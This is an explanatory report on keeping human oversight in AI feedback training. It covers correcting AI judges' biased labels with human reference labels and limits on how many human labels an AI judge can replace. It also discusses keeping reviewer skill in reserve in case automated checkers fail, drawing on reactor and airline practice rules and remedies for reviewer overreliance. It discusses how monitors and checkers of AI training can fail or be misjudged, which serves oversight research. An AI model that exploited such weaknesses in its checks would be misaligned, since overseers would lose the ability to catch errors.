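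The study is too small to support much more than this. It had nine volunteers, nearly all working on one narrow task for about an hour each, with no comparison group and no test of whether the revised criteria were better. It shows that experienced developers can fail to settle all their criteria before judging outputs, even on a task that looks simple, but it can't establish Shankar and colleagues' conclusion that doing so is impossible. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that the AI's suggestions covered what they had wanted. A model may therefore be able to draft most of a rubric, with people needed mainly to add criteria that nobody thought of at first.

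OpenAI and Anthropic also revised their labeling instructions during their early projects, but they learned from a mixture of labels, labelers' questions and the trained model's behavior, so it is hard to say how much grading contributed. An experiment to measure this could have half of a group of experts write a rubric after grading 50 answers and the other half write one without grading any. Other experts would then compare how well an AI judge did with each rubric.

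### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A small number of human labels can correct the average of a very large number of AI labels. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, and it takes one line:

estimate = average AI score over all items + average of (human score − AI score) over the human sample

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new assistant's answers to the old one's. Each comparison scores 1 if the new assistant wins and 0 if it loses. An AI judge has labeled a million comparisons, and people label a random 400 of them without seeing the judge's labels.

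With the human labels alone, and an even split between wins and losses, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. This is the typical size of the error due to chance in choosing the sample. The estimate will usually be within twice that, or about 5 points, of the truth.

Suppose the AI judge also labels the 400 comparisons and disagrees with people on 40 of them (10 percent), 20 in each direction. The difference between the human and AI scores is then 0 for 360 comparisons, +1 for 20 and −1 for 20. Its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the human scores. The standard error falls to √(0.10 ÷ 400), or about 0.016, and averaging over a million AI labels adds almost no error to that. The developer would need 1,000 human labels to get the same precision from people alone.

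The AI set doesn't have to be that large. With 400 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, the standard error is about 0.017. Matching that without the judge would take about 900 human labels. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimated prices, the combined set costs between $620 and $720, while 900 human labels cost about $1,170. The saving would be much greater with experts, who cost more.

The correction matters more when most of the disagreements go in the same direction. Suppose that in 32 of the 40 cases the judge chose the new assistant and the person chose the old one, and in the other 8 the reverse happened. The average difference is (8 − 32) ÷ 400, or −6 percentage points. If the judge's average over all the comparisons is 56 percent, the corrected estimate is 50 percent, and the new assistant is no better than the old one.

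The rate at which an AI judge agrees with people doesn't reveal the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90 percent agreement can score a model as much as 10 points too high or too low. They calculate that when two good models differ by only a few points, agreement would have to exceed 99 percent before a developer could rely on the judge's ranking without a correction.

Without human labels, the second half of the formula is missing and developers can't estimate the bias. Adding a million AI labels would make the result more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Adding a second AI judge wouldn't be enough either, since the two may share the bias. Judges give too much credit to some models and too little to others, so developers also can't measure the correction once and keep using it. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each pair of judge and model against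 correct labels. This means developers need new human labels for every new model, even if each batch is small.

The method corrects the average but not the individual labels, so a preference model trained on the AI labels will still learn the judge's bias. It also depends on the human labels being correct. If the 400 labelers' choices favor dead links, the correction will add that fault to the estimate. A developer therefore needs reference labels, which are careful human judgments made without seeing the judge's answer.

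*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the sample differently. It accounts for the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and allows both to vary between kinds of output, just as an audit can be adjusted for how readily its reviewers flag labels. The paper notes that most developers still treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times.

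### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, combining its labels with human labels can cut the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many AI labels there are.

The saving depends on the correlation (ρ) between the judge's scores and the correct ones. With the best possible weighting of human and AI labels, each human label is worth at most this many:

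value of a human label = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues showed that if the judge's agreement with the correct labels is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the value is at most 2.

The example with 400 labels exceeds this limit because it assumes a more accurate judge. The judge agrees with people 90 percent of the time, while the new assistant's score (its share of wins) is only 50 percent, so the condition for the limit doesn't hold. The correlation is 0.8, so ρ² is 0.64 and each human label counts as up to 2.8 labels. The simple formula gives a factor of 2.5, and weighting the AI labels slightly less raises it to 2.8.

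The table shows how quickly the advantage disappears. These are calculated cases with 400 human labels, a very large number of AI labels, and equal numbers of disagreements in each direction:

| Evaluated model's score | Judge's agreement | Standard error, people only | Standard error, simple formula | What 400 labels are worth with the best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.025 | 0.016 | 1,111 |
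| 50% | 85% | 0.025 | 0.019 | 784 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.025 | 0.026 | 507 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.015 | 0.016 | 498 |

In the last row, the model and the judge are each right 90 percent of the time. The judge marks 10 percent of the answers as wrong, but only half of those are. Its verdicts are little help in locating the model's rare mistakes, so the simple formula does slightly worse than ignoring the judge. The best weighting never does worse than using human labels alone, but here it makes 400 human labels only as useful as about 500 without the judge.

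The 73 percent in the third row is roughly how often OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other. If an AI judge agrees with a labeler no more often than that on which answer is more helpful, even millions of its preference labels add little to the human ones. Assuming only ten percent disagreement is optimistic for judgments of helpfulness, but more realistic for errors that anyone can confirm, such as a dead link.

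In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the factor nearly always stayed below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it rose above 2 only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. Choosing the human sample more cleverly rarely raised the factor above 2 for the best models.

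The limit doesn't apply to tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, checking that a program passes its tests is far simpler than writing it, and a judge with the right tool can be more accurate than the model it checks, even if the model is new. If a judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 10. The limit is tight when the new model is better than every available judge and no external check can verify its answers.

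Dorner and colleagues point out that their proof also applies to people, because it covers any evaluator whose labels differ from the correct ones, including crowdworkers with poor instructions. If a model has become better at a subject than ordinary labelers, 10,000 labels from those labelers can't replace more than half of the expert labels a developer needs. For the strongest models, the hardest people to replace are those who can still tell which answer is right.

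## How much human skill must be kept in reserve?

Keeping people in practice at telling which answer is right costs money, and the expense is hard to justify while an AI tool catches nearly all the errors. A developer could let their skill decline and plan to retrain them if the tool fails. That plan works only if something else catches the errors until the training is finished.

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, built a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, an organization's staff look for a specified kind of error with help from an automated checker that sometimes becomes unusable. At an AI developer, the staff could be people who review an AI judge's labels, and the checker could be a second model that rates how likely each label is to be wrong. The checker could become unusable because the service is down. It could also become unusable while still running,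 if the developer discovers that it overlooks dead links just as the judge does, or begins training a model whose answers are unlike anything the checker was tested on.

### Adding up the evidence

The model measures detection with the square of d', because squares can be added when the sources of evidence are independent:

d'² = baseline evidence + human skill + what the checker adds

The baseline is what people can see without special training, and human skill is what training and practice add. When the checker fails, people have only the baseline and their skill to rely on.

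Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 3 working alone and the checker has a d' of 4. Together they have a d' of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². The combined d' is less than 7 because combining two noisy readings of the same label cancels only some of the noise.

If reviewers keep false alarms at 5 percent, their hit rate is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below d' − 1.645. The hit rate is 91 percent for the reviewer alone, 99 percent for the checker alone and 99.96 percent for the two together. Adding the reviewer to the checker therefore raises the hit rate by less than one percentage point.

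### Why a better checker can leave less skill

Gan and Gan's main result follows from this. The table shows how much an organization gains by raising its human skill from 2 to 3, with a baseline of 0.25 and false alarms at 5 percent:

| Checker's own d'² | Errors caught with skill of 2 | Errors caught with skill of 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working checker | 44% | 56% | 12 points |
| 2.25 | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
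| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

If the checker is unusable a fifth of the time, the extra skill catches about 8.4 more errors in every 100 with the weak checker, but only about 2.5 more with the strong one. An organization willing to pay for the skill if it caught at least five more errors in 100 would therefore buy it with the weak checker but not with the strong one. The skill is equally useful in both cases when the checker fails, but it adds much less the rest of the time if the checker is strong.

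To see how far this could go, Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each loses 15 percent of its skill per period and can replace it by training people or by keeping some routine work for them to do by hand. Each chooses whatever minimizes its total cost, including the full harm from missed errors. The checker then fails after working for a long time:

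| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers are illustrative, because Gan and Gan did not estimate the costs or the rate of skill loss from any real organization. The simulation shows that a careful organization could end up in this position, but not that any has.

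A developer that cares only about the average should prefer the better checker and the smaller reserve. Over a long history that includes the failures, the organization with the best checker has a lower total cost and misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organization with the worst checker. During failures, though, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent.

The average is misleading if errors become more common just when the checker fails. The simulation assumes they don't, but in AI training they easily could. A new model might make unfamiliar mistakes that the AI judge often misjudges and the checker can't recognize. An organization that planned for the usual error rate would then have kept too little human skill.

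Organizations that bear only part of the harm they cause keep even less human skill in reserve. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails. An AI developer may be in a similar position, because users bear some of the harm from a badly trained assistant.

Instead of minimizing average cost, an organization can set a minimum, such as requiring people to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this rule adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organizations using them already keep enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, it adds about 15 percent to the cost. A minimum also means the organization doesn't have to estimate how often the checker will fail, which is hard when it has rarely or never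 failed.

How long failures last also matters. A checker could be unusable for a fifth of the time because of many short failures or a few long ones. Training takes effect in the next period, so it helps a lot in a long failure but not in one that has ended by then. In the model, an organization whose checker has just failed therefore has more reason to rebuild human skill if failures tend to last.

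### When the result doesn't hold

The analysis so far assumes that human skill and a good checker can substitute for each other, but some tools make skill more valuable. Suppose a checker finds the relevant passage in a drug manual, but only a pharmacist can tell whether that passage contradicts the AI's answer. A checker that finds more passages would give the pharmacist more to do, so the developer would have a reason to keep more skill as the checker improved.

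Very strict limits on false alarms can have a similar effect. If reviewers may flag no more than about 2.3 percent of correct labels, and they catch fewer than half of the errors, a little more evidence of either kind can make further evidence more useful. Even then, a better checker lowers the best amount to invest in skill if the checker could catch at least half of the errors with only the baseline evidence to help it. Most checkers worth relying on would probably meet that condition.

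The result also depends on people contributing while the checker works. If reviewers stepped in only when it failed, improving its accuracy would not by itself make their skill less valuable, but making it fail less often would.

The independence assumption is harder to defend for label review because people and AI models can share biases. If a reviewer and a checker tend to miss the same errors, adding their squared d' values overestimates their combined sensitivity.

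Finally, Gan and Gan accept that there would be less reason to worry about the reserve if skill faded slowly or if a modest training program could replace what people lose.

### Covering the time until new reviewers are ready

A developer that wants to guarantee a minimum level of human skill has to work out how much to keep in reserve. That amount depends only on the target, the rate at which skill is lost and the time that training takes, regardless of whether AI caused the loss.

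Suppose a share q of the team's skill survives each period. A team that starts with skill K has q × K one period later and q² × K the period after that. If the checker fails today and new training first helps L periods from now, the last period the team must cover on its own is L − 1 periods away. Its skill will then be q^(L−1) × K, and this has to be at least the required amount. Dividing gives the rule:

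skill needed at the start = required skill ÷ (survival rate)^(lag − 1)

Suppose a developer wants its label reviewers to catch 90 percent of cases of a specified error, such as an AI judge preferring an answer that gives a dangerous dose of medicine, with 5 percent false alarms. Those rates require a d' of 2.93, or 8.56 when squared. Someone without training has a squared d' of 0.25, enough to catch only about 13 percent of the errors at the same false alarm rate. The remaining 8.31 has to come from skill.

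Now suppose the team loses 10 percent of its skill each quarter and needs four quarters to train new reviewers. The survival rate is 0.9 and the lag is 4, so the team must start with 8.31 ÷ 0.9³, or about 11.4. The table compares this team with one that has exactly the required skill on the day the checker fails:

| Quarter | Skill, starting at 11.4 | Errors caught | Skill, starting at 8.31 | Errors caught |
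|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.40 | 96% | 8.31 | 90% |
| 2 | 10.26 | 94% | 7.48 | 87% |
| 3 | 9.23 | 92% | 6.73 | 84% |
| 4 | 8.31 | 90% | 6.06 | 81% |

A team that must always catch at least 90 percent must therefore start out able to catch about 96 percent. Reviewers who barely pass a test set at the required standard have no margin for any decline in skill.

Training already under way reduces the margin needed. If a group of trainees will add 1 unit of skill at the start of the third quarter, the team can begin with about 10.2 units. Departing reviewers lower the survival rate, and experienced people who join count as additions. If checking labels by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, they will lose less skill than the rule assumes.

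The reserve needed depends heavily on how much skill people lose each quarter while reviewing AI labels, which nobody has measured. With a loss of 5 percent, the team in the example would need a starting skill of 9.7, and with 20 percent it would need 16.2. If the loss were 20 percent and training took two years, the team would need to start at almost 40, which is a d' above 6 and unlikely for any real reviewer. A reserve is therefore practical only if skill fades fairly slowly or training is fairly quick.

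The target may also be unattainable for some judgments. A d' of 2.93 is plausible for an error with a clear answer, such as a wrong dose, but not for deciding which of two answers is more helpful, where even trained labelers often disagree. At the other extreme, anyone can find a dead link by clicking on it, so the baseline is high and the developer needs to keep almost no skill in reserve for that error.

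Measuring a reserve takes many test cases. Gan and Gan suggest testing reviewers without the checker, using seeded errors where natural ones are too rare. If a team at the example's starting level were tested on 100 wrong labels and 100 right ones, the standard error of its squared d' would be about 2.1. The loss in the first quarter is only 1.1, so one such test could easily miss it. If 50 reviewers of similar skill each took the test, the standard error of their average would be about 0.3.

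The same tests can show whether reviewers use the checker well. Suppose reviewers have a squared d' of 8.56 without the checker, and the checker has 6.25 by itself. Together they should reach about 14.8. If they reach only 11, some of the evidence is being wasted. The reviewers and the checker may be detecting the same things, or the reviewers may be deferring to the checker when they should trust themselves. This comparison works best if the checker gives a graded score, because a plain pass or fail discards some of the checker's information.

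### Rules that already require practice

The law sets minimum amounts of practice in nuclear power and aviation. Under *Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active license. That is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a ninth of a full-time job. Before returning to the controls, operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under the direction of a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

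Operators must also take a comprehensive written exam and an operating test every year under the companion rule on requalification, which FindLaw reproduces. These are part of a training program that repeats at least every two years. The rule lists events for operators to practice. They must handle a loss of coolant or of electrical power every year, and a failure of the nuclear instruments or a malfunction in certain automatic controls every two years. They can practice on a simulator if it closely resembles their own control room, and a plant can replace the list with another training program if the regulator approves it.

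The practice and tests probably do more than the shifts to prepare operators for an emergency. An operator can watch a plant for seven shifts without handling a fault, which was Bainbridge's point about monitoring. For the same reason, requiring each reviewer to spend 60 hours a quarter on labels would achieve little if they spent those hours approving a checker's verdicts.

These rules may soon change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026), list operator licenses among the regulations the commission is revising. In September, the commission proposed a broad overhaul that would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The commission's summary of the changes doesn't mention the minimum number of shifts.

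Airline pilots have a much lighter requirement. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* bars pilots from serving on an airline crew unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days, in the air or in an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must pass a test that is harder than the routine practice. They must make three more takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including one takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and one landing after an instrument approach in the poorest conditions the airline may fly in. The check pilot must certify that they are proficient and can ask for further maneuvers.

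The rule doesn't require any hand flying between takeoff and landing, when pilots rely on automation most. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew manually (*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016). Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

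The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analyzed their data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them, so the pilots had almost no chance to practice.

Asking pilots how much they practice may not reveal weak manual skills. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On average, the pilots still scored below the FAA's standard when they flew maneuvers using only basic instruments. Formal tests can miss weak skills too. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could during the evaluation, to reduce the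 chance of a mistake.

The FAA agreed that it should develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training, and pointed to new training requirements that airlines had to meet by 2019. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew these would be enough. The audit is almost eleven years old and may not describe airlines today, but it is still a useful warning for an AI developer that encourages its reviewers to work unaided now and then. The developer won't know whether reviewers have kept their skill unless it records how often they work unaided and tests them with the AI tools switched off.

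Gan and Gan suggest that organizations borrow three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection target, not on hours. In the label example, a team that loses 10 percent of its skill each quarter needs to gain 1.14 units a quarter through practice and training to stay at 11.4. The hours required depend on how much people learn per hour, which nobody has measured for label review.

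### Protection that may cost less

A developer can keep less human skill in reserve, and sometimes none, if it adds a second checker or a delay, pauses training, or tolerates more false alarms.

A second checker reduces the need for human skill most when it works differently from the first. If it has a squared d' of 6.25 and makes unrelated mistakes, the skill required of people falls from 8.31 to 2.06, and the team can start at about 2.8 instead of 11.4. For errors that a simple program can detect, such as dead links, using one is almost certainly cheaper than keeping skilled people. Another language model that misses the same errors is a much worse choice, because the developer would be relying on evidence it doesn't have.

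Preference labels can wait for a checker because they don't change in the meantime. If the checker will be back next week, holding a batch of labels until then delays it by a week but requires no reserve. Waiting a year for new reviewers would be impractical for a developer that releases several models a year. A delay may also give former reviewers time to refresh their skill. If they can return to their old standard in a few weeks, keeping their contact details could be much cheaper than keeping them all in constant practice.

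If the preference model has already learned from the suspect labels, the developer may have to suspend the training run as well. Suppose a reserve costs $200,000 every quarter and each pause costs $1 million. Pausing is cheaper if the checker fails less than once every five quarters on average. This comparison assumes that managers will stop a run even when a release is due. Pausing training also doesn't fix a model that people are already using.

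Accepting more false alarms is the easiest change to make. If reviewers may flag 20 percent of correct labels instead of 5 percent, they need a skill of 4.26 to catch 90 percent of the errors, about half as much as before. With the same loss and training time, the team could start with a skill of about 5.8. At the same skill, the simulated organization with the best checker would catch 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent when the checker first failed.

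The drawback is that reviewers flag more good labels. In a set of 10,000 labels with 200 wrong, false alarms rise from 490 to 1,960. If an expert spends ten minutes examining each one, the extra 1,470 take about 245 hours. The developer could instead discard the flagged labels. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that an AI-made comparison costs one to two cents, so the extra labels cost less than $30 to make, and discarding them is much cheaper than keeping highly skilled reviewers. But the good labels that reviewers flag may mostly be on difficult subjects, and discarding those would leave the assistant with too few examples of the questions where it most needs them.

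### A trial that could test the idea

Gan and Gan propose an experiment to test whether better checking tools erode the skill of the people who use them. Teams that do the same kind of checking would all receive a new tool, but at different times and in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge design. During the rollout, some teams would have used the tool for months while others hadn't started, so researchers could compare the two groups without permanently denying anyone the tool.

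The trial would run as follows:

1. Researchers test every team's unaided skill before anyone has the tool.
2. Teams receive the tool in random order. Teams that work closely together get it at the same time, so that its effects don't spread to those still waiting.
3. Researchers record how much people rely on the tool, how much checking they still do themselves and what training they receive.
4. At intervals, they take the tool away and test everyone on new cases with known answers.
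5. They also give some teams, chosen at random, extra training to replace the lost practice.

The analysis has to allow for the date of each test, because more teams have the tool as time passes. Otherwise, a general change, such as harder cases later in the year, could look like an effect of the tool. If skill fell in teams with the tool but not in those that also received the extra training, lost practice would be a likely cause.

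Real failures of a checker are weaker evidence than a trial, because a change in the software might both break the checker and make the work harder. People would then do badly even if their skill hadn't changed. Comparing unaided performance before and after a tool arrives, as the Polish colonoscopy study did, is cheaper than a trial but can't show why performance changed.

An AI developer could run this trial fairly easily, because it can split its reviewers into teams, control which tools they see and plant errors in the labels. But the comparison between teams ends once every team has the tool. If the last team receives it after six months, the trial can't measure a loss that takes two years to appear. To measure slower losses, the developer would have to keep some teams waiting much longer for a tool that probably makes their daily work better.

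## Which human roles should be kept?

A developer that pays for skilled reviewers still has to decide what they should do all week. Labeling combined several jobs, and AI feedback replaces some of them much better than others. The table puts the same four questions to six roles that people could keep:

| Role | What people add | What happens without them | Who needs which skill | How they keep it up |
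|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and revising principles | A decision about what the developer wants | Every label inherits the gaps | Researchers and subject experts who can put a standard into words | Grading some outputs before each revision |
| Making reference labels | A measurement with different errors from the judge's | Nobody can estimate the judge's bias | Subject experts who can judge unaided | Regular unaided labeling |
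| Resolving disagreements | A ruling on whether somebody erred or the instructions are unclear | Majority votes hide unclear instructions | Experts for facts, and whoever controls the instructions for the rest | Regular cases, with written reasons |
| Reading unselected outputs | Notice of failures nobody has named | The developer finds only what it looks for | Researchers who know how current models fail | A random sample every week |
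| Testing the AI judge | Ideas for new tests | The judge passes old tests while new biases spread | Researchers and outside testers who can think of ways it might fail | New tests for each new judge |
| Deciding to stop or change training | Authority and responsibility | Reviewers report faults and training continues | Managers who can follow the evidence | Rehearsals |

### Work that people can do occasionally

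People don't have to write principles every week, and models can draft them, but a badly worded principle does far more damage than a careless labeler. In the Constitutional AI experiment, each of the 16 principles guided an average of about 11,400 comparisons. The people who revise a principle should grade some recent outputs first, because grading often changes what people think they want. Someone who returns to the principles after a year without doing this may write rules against the previous model's failures.

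Human testing of the AI judge can also be occasional. Suppose a researcher suspects that a judge ignores dead links. They take 200 answers with working links, make a copy of each in which the link leads nowhere, and have the judge compare each answer with its copy. A judge that checks links should nearly always choose the original. If it does so only 104 times, it is probably guessing, since guessing would typically produce a count within about seven of 100. A program can repeat this test on every new judge, so people are useful mainly for thinking of faults to test. Outsiders can help because the researchers who wrote the judge's instructions have probably already tested for the faults they had in mind.

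The decision to stop training comes up rarely, but it matters a great deal who can make it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to use it, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly.

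AI developers can easily split these conditions between different people. A contract labeler may notice that the judge prefers dangerous doses of medicine but have no power to act on it, while an executive who could act may know only that the scores are rising, and has a release date to meet. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organization can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. In their example of a better arrangement, a hospital's compliance officer can use patients' reports to require retraining.

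A developer could let any senior reviewer put a hold on a batch of labels, and require a manager who lifts the hold to write down why. It could also set limits in advance, so that if reference labels show the judge is wrong on more than, for example, 5 percent of medical comparisons, training on those comparisons stops until somebody finds the cause. A program can apply the limit, but people still have to choose it and decide what to change when it is exceeded. They can practice these decisions on invented cases, as reactor operators rehearse a loss of coolant.

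### Work that needs regular practice

Developers need new reference labels for each model, because a judge's bias can change with the model it judges. This work alone probably isn't enough to keep labelers in practice, although nobody knows how many hours they need. Suppose a developer releases three models a year and collects 400 reference labels for each, split among ten labelers who take five minutes per comparison. Each labeler then works only about ten hours a year. By comparison, a US reactor operator must work at least 56 hours every quarter to keep an active license.

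With three reviewers instead of ten, each would get about 33 hours a year, but together they would know fewer subjects, and losing one would hurt the developer more. The developer could instead keep the larger team and give it extra comparisons with known answers. This costs more but also gives labelers feedback, which they rarely get. The expense seems worthwhile for subjects like medicine, where a wrong label could be dangerous.

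Some reference labels should come from people outside the company. In Anthropic's early work, researchers and labelers often disagreed, so the people who write the instructions can be a poor guide to how others judge the same answers.

One human role is reading a random sample of outputs without a list of faults to look for. Bai and colleagues noticed harsh replies and stock reassurance by reading outputs, and Sun and colleagues found Dromedary's short answers the same way. A developer can also have a model read everything and report whatever looks odd, but the model may examine the wrong thing, as one did when it wrote questions about the gardening advice although the problem was the AI's behavior.

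The chance that a random sample contains at least one example of a fault is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of outputs with the fault)^(number read)

Reading a random sample of outputs finds common faults with little effort but is a poor way to find very rare ones. If a fault affects 5 percent of outputs, a person who reads 60 has a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If it affects one output in 1,000, the reader needs about 3,000 outputs for the same chance, or 50 hours at a minute each. A reader who recognizes the fault only half the time needs about 6,000. To find very rare faults, developers need people or models that deliberately provoke failures.

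Checking an AI's work can also be dull. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which small groups of experts in computer science or psychology checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, to make sure it had graded borderline cases fairly, or to pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

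The workshops were small and measured people's experience, not how many errors they caught. Still, they suggest that a developer should give readers a sample small enough to read properly. A program should choose the sample, because people who pick what they enjoy reading won't see a representative set of outputs.

Resolving disagreements takes less time if somebody sorts them first. In the earlier audit example, 1,000 blind labels produced 212 disagreements with the AI judge, only 16 of which were the judge's errors. Settling all 212 at ten minutes each would take about 35 hours. A fact-checking tool could quickly settle many of the factual ones, such as whether a filing deadline is right. In others, the labeler and the judge may both have followed the instructions but read them differently, and only someone with authority over the instructions can decide which reading the developer wants.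 An AI judge can point out the ambiguity, but a developer that simply takes the majority of 32 AI verdicts may never learn of it.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of AI feedback, researchers worried about lost skill, and those who favor selected human labels all have reason to keep people writing principles and checking finished models. They also have reason to keep human reference labels, since even Lee and colleagues used human labels to choose the instructions for their AI judge.

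Researchers disagree about whether to keep human work that has no immediate use. Suppose a team spends 50 hours in a quarter reading 3,000 random outputs and finds nothing new. A supporter of AI feedback could reasonably propose reading 500 next time. Someone persuaded by Bainbridge would object that the reading also keeps people familiar with normal outputs, which helps them recognize abnormal ones. Researchers who favor case selection might prefer to spend the 50 hours on comparisons where the AI judge has low confidence. That would probably correct more labels per hour, but it would miss errors the judge makes with high confidence.

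A developer can collect evidence on which human roles to keep by recording how it first learned of each fault, whether from an AI monitor, a selected case, a user's complaint or random reading. If two years of random reading turn up no faults that the other methods missed, the case for keeping it becomes much weaker. At $100 an hour, reading 3,000 outputs costs about $5,000, so a developer can afford to continue random reading while it collects this evidence.

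### Protecting reviewers' judgment

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies for people whose oversight of AI agents has become careless. Several also suit label reviewers, though most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other kinds of work.

The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such systems.

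Having reviewers record their view before they see the judge's verdict also lets a developer check whether the verdict improved their labels, which the final labels alone can't show. Suppose a reviewer labels 200 comparisons, then sees the judge's verdicts and changes 20 labels to match. If reference answers show that 14 of the changes were right and six were wrong, the judge's advice helped overall but also led the reviewer to abandon six correct labels.

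Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular unaided work and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The evidence for unaided work is indirect. For example, airline pilots who had flown more recently flew more precisely. Nobody seems to have tested rotation on label reviewers, and the Polish colonoscopy study is a reason to choose the schedule carefully. If people work less carefully without AI while they still use it on other days, a month of unaided work may be better than one unaided day a week. The trial that Gan and Gan propose could compare the two schedules.

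Another remedy is to separate reviewers from anyone who gains when the AI's output is approved. The researcher who built the judge shouldn't have the last word on whether it is biased, and the manager of a delayed release shouldn't choose which labels to audit. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers should remove targets that discourage careful checking. For example, a developer that scores reviewers by how often they agree with the AI judge rewards them for copying it. The incentive argument is strong, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no experiment that measures how much separation improves error detection.

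They also suggest monitoring the reviewers. An employer could watch for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same, or for reviewers who disagree with the AI less and less. One of their new proposals is to track whether people look for more evidence when the stakes rise. In label review, the software could record whether someone opens the sources for an answer about medicine. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may change their behavior just to score well. For example, reviewers who know the software tracks their clicks could open every source without reading any.

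Checks that use planted errors are harder to pass by going through the motions, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They point out that planted errors, breaks, rotation and separate roles keep working even after a reviewer's judgment has worsened. For example, a tired reviewer who doesn't realize they need a break will still get one if it is scheduled.

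### Choosing the principles as a right

So far, the case for each role has depended on what people can notice or measure. Some people also think the public should help choose an AI's principles because they have a right to, whether or not they choose well. This idea is the basis for Coyne's third role for labelers, which gives them authority as representatives of the public. Just as a perfect election forecast wouldn't remove the need to hold the election, an AI judge that perfectly predicted what people want wouldn't give them a say.

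In 2023, Anthropic tested public input with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers kept statements that had support across groups with different opinions, removed duplicates and turned the rest into a constitution. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own principles, and it placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics.

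The test results don't settle whether the public has a right to choose. If the public's model had scored worse, someone who believes in that right could still have preferred it, just as people don't cancel elections that produce bad policies. Who took part and how much power they had are more relevant. Anthropic ran its experiment only in the United States, made the editorial decisions with its partner, and was not bound to use the result in its products.

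OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its written specification, and changed some parts where the two differed. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's 2026 constitution commented on the text but didn't vote on it. In all three cases, the company had the final say, so they are better described as consultation than public control.

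People could reasonably object to giving the public more power than this. A majority could choose principles that treat a minority badly, and a vote in one country would affect users in others. A company might also argue that people who dislike its assistant can use a different one. That argument is weaker if only a few companies make the best models, or if an employer or government office chooses the assistant people have to deal with. The risk to minorities is a good reason to limit what a majority can decide, as national constitutions do, but not to leave every decision to the company.

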